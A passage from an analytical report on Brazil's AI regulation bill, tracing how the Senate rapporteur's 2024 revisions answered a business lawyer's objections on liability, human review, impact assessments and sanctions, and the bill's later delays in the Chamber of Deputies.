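None of these figures measured the cost of Brazil's bill, which imposed different duties and allowed lighter rules for small firms. Vainzof's request for a regulatory impact analysis was more useful than his figures, because the analysis could have produced an estimate for Brazil.

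### Small firms and the audit court

Vainzof also said that 74% of Brazil's micro, small and medium-sized companies were using AI and 90% were seeking to adopt it. He gave no source and didn't explain what counted as use. A shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot and a lender that scores customers could both be in the 74%, although the bill would treat them very differently.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the letter he had signed five weeks earlier, which described most Brazilian organisations as beginners with AI. If 74% is right, many small firms had a stake in the bill, but the figure doesn't measure how many used high-risk systems and would have faced the heavier costs.

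For a Brazilian authority on the dangers of regulation, he turned to the Tribunal de Contas da União, the federal audit court. Marcelo Almeida of the software association ABES had already cited its opinion that creating too many rights could hold back technology. Vainzof listed four possible effects the court had identified:

- dependence on imported technology as AI development in Brazil stagnated
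- barriers for startups and smaller companies
- less competitive Brazilian exports
- difficulty keeping AI professionals in the country

The court audits federal spending and has no stake in selling AI, so its concern deserves more weight than a trade association's. But by Vainzof's account, the court described possible effects without estimating their likelihood or size. Neither he nor Almeida said which version of the bill the court had examined. The text before the Senate was four days old, and Vainzof had just praised two of its changes.

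### Whether it was too early to regulate

Vainzof wanted Brazil to prioritize training workers, helping small companies adopt AI, and providing computing power. He ended by asking whether the benefits of having a law by the end of the year justified the risks.

Geber Ramalho, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Pernambuco, shared these priorities. He compared the bill to building a wall and forgetting the house. But he also called regulation necessary and thought the text was good overall, so his speech doesn't support delaying the law until the investment arrives.

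Aranha, by then a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, spoke immediately after Vainzof. She said that five years earlier she would have understood the claim that it was too early, but that generative AI was now affecting creative work and copyright, and some of the damage could be irreversible. Frazão had also argued earlier that harmful practices can become so established that they are very difficult to undo.

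Aranha also argued that regulation and development are compatible, because rules adjusted to risk make a new technology more trustworthy and give investors more security. This is plausible, but she offered no figures, so the session produced no good evidence on whether the bill would raise or lower investment in Brazil.

She was more specific about credit scoring, which the new text had left off its high-risk list. She wanted lenders and credit bureaus to test their models for discrimination and correct any they found. She thought this would cost them little compared with complying with existing financial regulation. With her proposal, a new law could add to the LGPD a duty to look for bias before a customer complains.

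Kaufman, like Vainzof, wanted more time. She thought the new version was much better than the first but not ready for a vote. Before Vainzof spoke, Gomes had answered her and Almeida, agreeing that the text needed adjustments but saying they could be made in the committee, in the full Senate and in the Chamber without stopping the bill.

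## What the rapporteur's reports and the December 2024 vote did with his requests

On 11 June 2024 Gomes expected the Senate to vote within about a week. The vote came six months later, after he had presented three more versions of the bill. The text that passed on 10 December met several of the objections Vainzof had raised in the chamber.

### From June to December

The committee took up the June report on 18 June, and its members got more time to study it. Senator Pontes had asked for five more hearings. The committee fitted all the guests into three, according to Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Senator Viana opened the hearing of 3 July by calling it the twelfth and last. Its guests included Google, the banking federation Febraban and the singer Marisa Monte, who spoke about copyright.

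Gomes read a new version the next day, having accepted 21 amendments in full and 20 in part. The committee was due to consider it on 9 July. Senator Marcos Rogério asked to delay the debate and the vote, and the committee postponed the bill, according to the Senate's record of Pacheco's proposal.

After the July hearing, the committee held another on 4 September, also at Pontes's request, on self-regulation and good practice. Vainzof had argued for self-regulation since 2022, but he was not among the five guests, who included Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio and Christina Aires, a lawyer for the national industry confederation (CNI).

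The committee did not meet again until 28 November, when Gomes read a new version. Senators filed 49 amendments between that day and 3 December, when he presented another revision. The committee approved the bill on 5 December by symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without counting individual votes.

The full Senate approved the substitute text on 10 December 2024. The official record gives no vote count but lists four senators who opposed the text: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Gomes recommended rejecting every remaining plenary amendment, and the only change to the committee's text was a wording adjustment to Article 44. His explanations to the committee on 5 December are therefore a good guide to what the Senate passed.

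### Seven requests compared

| Request | 2023 bill | June 2024 report | Approved text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave civil liability to existing law | Art. 27: strict liability for high and excessive risk, presumed fault for the rest | Ch. V, Arts. 32–33: consumer code and Civil Code apply | Arts. 35–36: same approach | Met |
| Rely on sector regulators | Arts. 32 and 34: a central authority coordinates the agencies | Arts. 16, 41 and 42: agencies' technical rules prevail in their markets | Art. 47: central authority acts only where a sector has no regulator | Partly met |
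| Delete the general right to human participation | Art. 5, IV | Art. 5, III | Gone from Art. 5; human review in Art. 6 for high-risk systems | Met |
| Delete the preliminary assessment | Art. 13: compulsory | Art. 12: compulsory | Art. 12: good practice | Partly met |
| Less detail on impact assessments | Arts. 22–26 | Arts. 25–31 | Art. 25 onwards, with fewer requirements | Partly met |
| No new administrative sanctions | Art. 36 | Art. 46 | Art. 50 | Refused |
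| Wait before legislating | In force after one year | In force after 730 days, with some rules earlier | Passed in December 2024 | Refused |

These results are not Vainzof's own verdict, since his last known statement to the Senate came six months before the vote.

The entry on liability differs from the comparison table in Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes's dissertation, which lists strict liability as kept. By June, the bill no longer contained its own strict liability rule, leaving only the liability that the consumer code and the Civil Code already imposed.

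Gomes justified the change by writing that much AI was already part of daily life and that the two codes had proved adequate. His argument is reasonable for spellcheckers but less persuasive for generative AI, which his own report listed as a cause for concern because it could produce convincing forgeries.

The rapporteur also gave victims some help with proof, which had been Idec's main worry. Under the June text, a judge could reverse the burden of proof if the victim lacked the means to produce evidence, or if the way a system worked made it too burdensome to show what had caused the damage. The text did not automatically presume that businesses were at fault, but a judge could still apply that presumption in a particular case.

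### Human participation, version by version

A woman whom a bank's AI system refuses a loan would have had different rights under each version.

The 2023 bill gave her a right to human participation in the decision, taking account of the context and the state of the technology. Article 10 also let her request human intervention or review if the decision had significant legal effects or significantly affected her interests. The bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, so the bank would also have faced the stricter duties.

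In June, Gomes kept the right to participation but also limited it according to the system's level of risk. Article 6 offered human intervention or review where a system was high-risk or had "relevant legal effects". The report defined these effects as negative consequences that change, block or end a person's rights and freedoms. The bank could have argued that refusing a loan had no such effect, because nobody has a right to one.

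It could also have pointed out that Article 14 no longer named credit scoring as high-risk. In *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) rejected an amendment to remove credit assessment from the list, writing that such assessment undeniably had important consequences for people and should stay high-risk, but the list that followed left it out. The woman's best argument would have been that credit is an essential private service, a category the list did include.

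Even if she had won that argument, the bank could have avoided human review by proving that a review was impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It would then have had to find another effective way to re-examine the decision and consider her arguments.

By December the general right to participation was gone. Article 5 kept three rights for everyone, whatever the system's risk level: to know that they are dealing with AI, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. Article 6 now covered only high-risk systems. The woman would get human review if credit counted as an essential service or if a regulator classified credit scoring as high-risk. Otherwise she could rely on the LGPD, which lets people request a review of fully automated decisions but doesn't require a human to carry it out.

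Vainzof had objected that the right applied to trivial systems. Removing it solved that problem but weakened the position of people facing serious decisions that the high-risk list does not clearly cover.

On 5 December, Senator Humberto Costa described app workers who lose their accounts without learning why, and said human review of such decisions was elementary. Gomes rejected the amendments to strengthen the section on workers, saying that it offered minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the policy. Brasil de Fato reported that most of the rules in that section had been removed, including one to ensure human review of automated decisions affecting workers. Workers could still use Article 6, because decisions about dismissal were on the high-risk list.

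### The assessments and the sanctions

Vainzof had asked senators to delete Article 12. Gomes kept it but made the preliminary assessment voluntary for most systems, though developers of general-purpose and generative AI still had to do one. He told the committee he made it voluntary to respect and encourage economic freedom (Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024)).

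This could have left nothing to trigger the algorithmic impact assessment. The approved Article 25 avoids the problem by requiring the assessment for any high-risk system, whether or not the company has checked that the system is high-risk. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, can't escape the duty by skipping the preliminary assessment.

The voluntary check makes enforcement harder, however, because a regulator may first have to discover that a system exists and then work out its risk class. Under the June text, regulators could have asked any company for its assessment and reasons. Critics cited by Brasil de Fato thought the new wording left gaps that could exempt many kinds of AI system from key duties.

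Gomes also cut what he called excessive requirements from the impact assessment, and told regulators to take account of a system's life cycle when they set rules for it. Vainzof had complained about this level of detail. The duty to carry out an assessment remained, as did the requirement to publish its conclusions.

Vainzof won none of the changes he sought on sanctions. Gomes rejected five amendments on the subject, including at least one against combining penalties for the same conduct. Rejecting that rule was Gomes's least justified refusal, because a ban on double punishment would not have removed any duty from the bill.

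### Regulators and the high-risk list

Businesses got more of what they wanted on the regulators' powers. The approved Article 47 sets out the sector authorities' powers and limits the central authority to activities that have no regulator of their own. Gomes described this as filling a gap rather than creating overlapping powers.

The June report had already addressed part of the joint letter of May by defining the SIA as a system without hierarchical subordination between its members, as the letter requested. It also sent disputes between the coordinating authority and the other members to the federal government's mediation and conciliation chamber. This was a practical way to handle the conflicts over jurisdiction that the letter warned about, and a better one than deleting the coordinator's powers.

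The approved text kept the coordinator and gave the role to the ANPD, although Vainzof had told the jurists in 2022 that he did not advocate a central authority. He had also wanted companies on a council that would guide the regulators. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed seats in the SIA for employers' confederations, but Gomes refused because the system existed to coordinate public bodies, not to represent sectors.

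The provisions on self-regulation came closest to the model Vainzof had described in 2022. Under the June report, companies could write codes of good practice, sector authorities could approve them, and a company that followed one could cite its compliance as evidence of good faith if it faced a penalty. Companies could also form non-profit associations to set technical criteria, provided they did not restrict competition. The bill Pacheco introduced in May 2023 already allowed for the codes, so they can't be a response to Vainzof's later speeches.

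The high-risk list stayed open, which fits Vainzof's request for criteria that sectors could apply. Gomes argued that a closed list would make the law static and give an unfair advantage to companies whose dangerous uses were not on it. He accepted part of an amendment requiring regulators to give stronger reasons when they add a use. Brasil de Fato reported an attempt to stop regulators from adding any new uses, which Vainzof had not asked for.

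### Influence or coincidence

Gomes credited business groups several times but never linked a particular change to Vainzof. His clearest acknowledgement came in April, when he thanked both Fecomercio and ABES in connection with the use of existing regulators.

Gomes thanked more than 25 organisations in his June report, including "Fecomércio". He did not say which state's federation he meant or what it had contributed. He also thanked Idec and Instituto Alana, which had asked for stronger rules, so the thanks don't show that he adopted an organisation's requests.

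On 5 December the rapporteur thanked a shorter list of supporters of the text. It included Fiesp, for which Vainzof had spoken in 2023, as well as the CNI, Febraban and the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He did not mention Fecomercio or the Fórum Empresarial, and he did not name Vainzof in the June report or in December.

Gomes had changed the rules on liability and sector regulators before Vainzof spoke on 11 June, so the speech can't have caused those changes, though Fecomercio's earlier requests and the May letter may have contributed. Vainzof told senators that Fecomercio had asked for the liability change, but so had the 23 other signatories of the letter.

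The changes to people's rights and to the two assessments came after Vainzof's speech, so it could have influenced them. Gomes linked the new wording of Article 6 to amendments from Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira. He attributed the cuts to the impact assessment to amendments from the same three senators and from Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus. All of these amendments are numbered above 55, the highest number the committee had reached by 18 June, so the senators filed them after Vainzof spoke.

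They had heard many other people by then. The July hearings were about governance duties and impact assessments. Pontes had written a complete alternative bill of 22 articles, from which Gomes took only the principles.

The CNI probably had more influence than Vainzof at the end. In early December, Brasil de Fato listed it with Google and Meta among the bill's opponents. Two days after the date first set for the committee's vote, Gomes said the CNI had indicated its agreement with the text. If Gomes needed to win over an opponent, a national confederation that was still resisting had more bargaining power than a lawyer who had testified six months earlier.

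Some senators and many members of the public, however, defended the bill. Costa and Randolfe Rodrigues supported its provisions on reliable information, which Marcos Rogério feared would let the government decide what was true. Rodrigues read the names of artists who supported the copyright rules, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres. More than 35,000 people had backed the bill on Congress's public participation portal, according to Data Privacy Brasil.

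These disputes may have helped the business federations. In the committee's final debate, senators talked mostly about free expression, copyright and workers, and hardly mentioned preliminary assessments. Gomes could relax the assessment requirements without reopening the arguments that threatened the deal.

Vainzof seems to have been one of several people pushing senators in the same direction. The strongest evidence of his influence concerns sector regulators, where Gomes publicly credited a federation that Vainzof advised. The approved text also did what Vainzof had asked on human participation, but Gomes did not publicly connect it to his request.

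### Gomes's plan to legislate in stages

Gomes rejected the call to wait because he saw the Senate's vote as the first stage of a discussion that would need further phases, as he said at the July hearing. He said a dispute over a single word could hold up a whole report. In such cases the Senate could change the wording, move ahead with it, or leave the matter out so it could return before final approval.

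He was impatient with people who saw the lack of regulation as a way to protect their current position. He compared the bill to a 400-metre hurdles race and said nobody should try to put all the hurdles in the last hundred metres. In December he again called the committee's approval a first step, after which the Chamber would debate the bill and send it back to the Senate.

Article 78 of the approved text also requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs changing. Gomes offered it partly as a response to an amendment on interactive AI, a subject he thought needed more study and hearings.

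This is a reasonable answer to Vainzof's warning that a detailed law would become obsolete, since a legislature that waits for AI to stop changing may never act. But the clause only provides for studies and opinions, and Congress would still have to pass any amendment. Voting in stages also does little to help a company that must decide now whether to build its compliance around rules that may change.

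The 2023 bill would have taken effect a year after publication, but the June report extended this to two years for most provisions. Bans on excessive-risk systems and rules for general-purpose and generative AI would apply after 180 days. Gomes had extended the transition before Vainzof asked for more time.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate's vote did not make any of this law. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, based its August 2025 advice to companies on the December text and warned that the text could change before final approval.

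In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reported that deputies were still drafting their text and that Motta wanted to talk with the Senate before going further. In July the vote was delayed again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

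The Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber appears not to have voted on the bill since. Deputies can still restore the compulsory preliminary assessment or remove the sanctions that Vainzof opposed, and the Senate would then have to decide whether to accept their changes.
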